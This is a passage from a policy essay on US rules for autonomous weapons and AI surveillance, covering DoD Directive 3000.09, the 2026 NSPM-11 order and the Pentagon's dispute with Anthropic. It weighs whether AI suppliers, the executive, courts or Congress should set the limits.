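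American policy already permits autonomous weapons. The main document, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon must also work as intended, operate within a limited area and allow people to stop it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senior officials review many such weapons before development and again before use.

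Breaking Defense found that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to guide them, but no major new limits. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a review, and officials have since declined to discuss particular systems, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive allows waivers and does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

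In 2026 the administration began to loosen this policy, or at least to prepare to do so. In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it. The doctrine says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

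NSPM-11 then gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. In the autumn Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the officials in charge have set near-term deadlines for establishing it.

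Competition justifies some autonomous weapons much better than others. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to react faster than a person can, and it is unlikely to hit a civilian at sea. A drone that hunts tanks within a marked part of a battlefield is harder to judge, because refugees may be driving through the same area. A machine that picks out individual people in a city gains less from a few seconds' speed, and its mistakes kill bystanders. If China built such a machine, American forces would need a defence against it, but not necessarily one of their own. Planners should base their decisions on what rivals have fielded and not just on what they might field, or they will deepen the security dilemma.

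An unreliable weapon does not help win a war. Anthropic objected that today's models would endanger American troops as well as civilians, and the Pentagon could test that claim system by system. Deciding what counts as a fully autonomous weapon may be harder. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people disagree about what the term means, so a contract that simply banned such weapons would have invited disputes over nearly every system with some automatic function.

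### Who should set the limits

Suppliers know best what their models can't do, and they can refuse at once. But they aren't accountable to voters, and a government can replace them. On the day the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply it. Patel expects that within about a year of any refusal, many other developers will have models good enough to monitor camera feeds, including open-weight models that the government could run without anyone's permission. He still values Anthropic's stand because it helps establish an expectation that American governments don't use AI this way.

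The executive branch has the most military expertise and can change its rules quickly. Trump ordered the update of Directive 3000.09 with a single memorandum, and a later president could reverse it as easily. That flexibility is useful for technical standards on weapons but makes executive rules a poor protection against surveillance, because the executive would be limiting its own power. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 bars AI that would "enable unauthorized surveillance" and makes commanders personally accountable for complying. The strength of that protection depends on who may authorise surveillance and under what law.

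Courts can stop the government from punishing a company unlawfully, as Judge Lin did, but neither Anthropic ruling decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Judges also hesitate to intervene in wartime. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict". People rarely sue over secret surveillance because they seldom know about it.

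Congress is best placed to limit surveillance. It is slow, but its slowness does little harm here because the United States isn't racing China to monitor Americans. A statute could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to combine purchased data, camera footage and phone records into a profile of a citizen, and independent inspectors could check how agencies apply it. Patel distrusts most AI regulation because he fears officials would use vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" to punish companies that displease them. This statute would avoid that danger because it would restrain officials and give them no new power over companies. Patel himself calls for laws against AI-enabled mass surveillance.

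Congress could write the main safeguards of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons into law: tests under realistic conditions, a named commander responsible for each use, and confidential reports to the armed services committees on every review and waiver. The Pentagon would still decide which systems passed, and could revise its technical standards as rivals' weapons changed. A future defence secretary who wanted to abandon the reviews would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.
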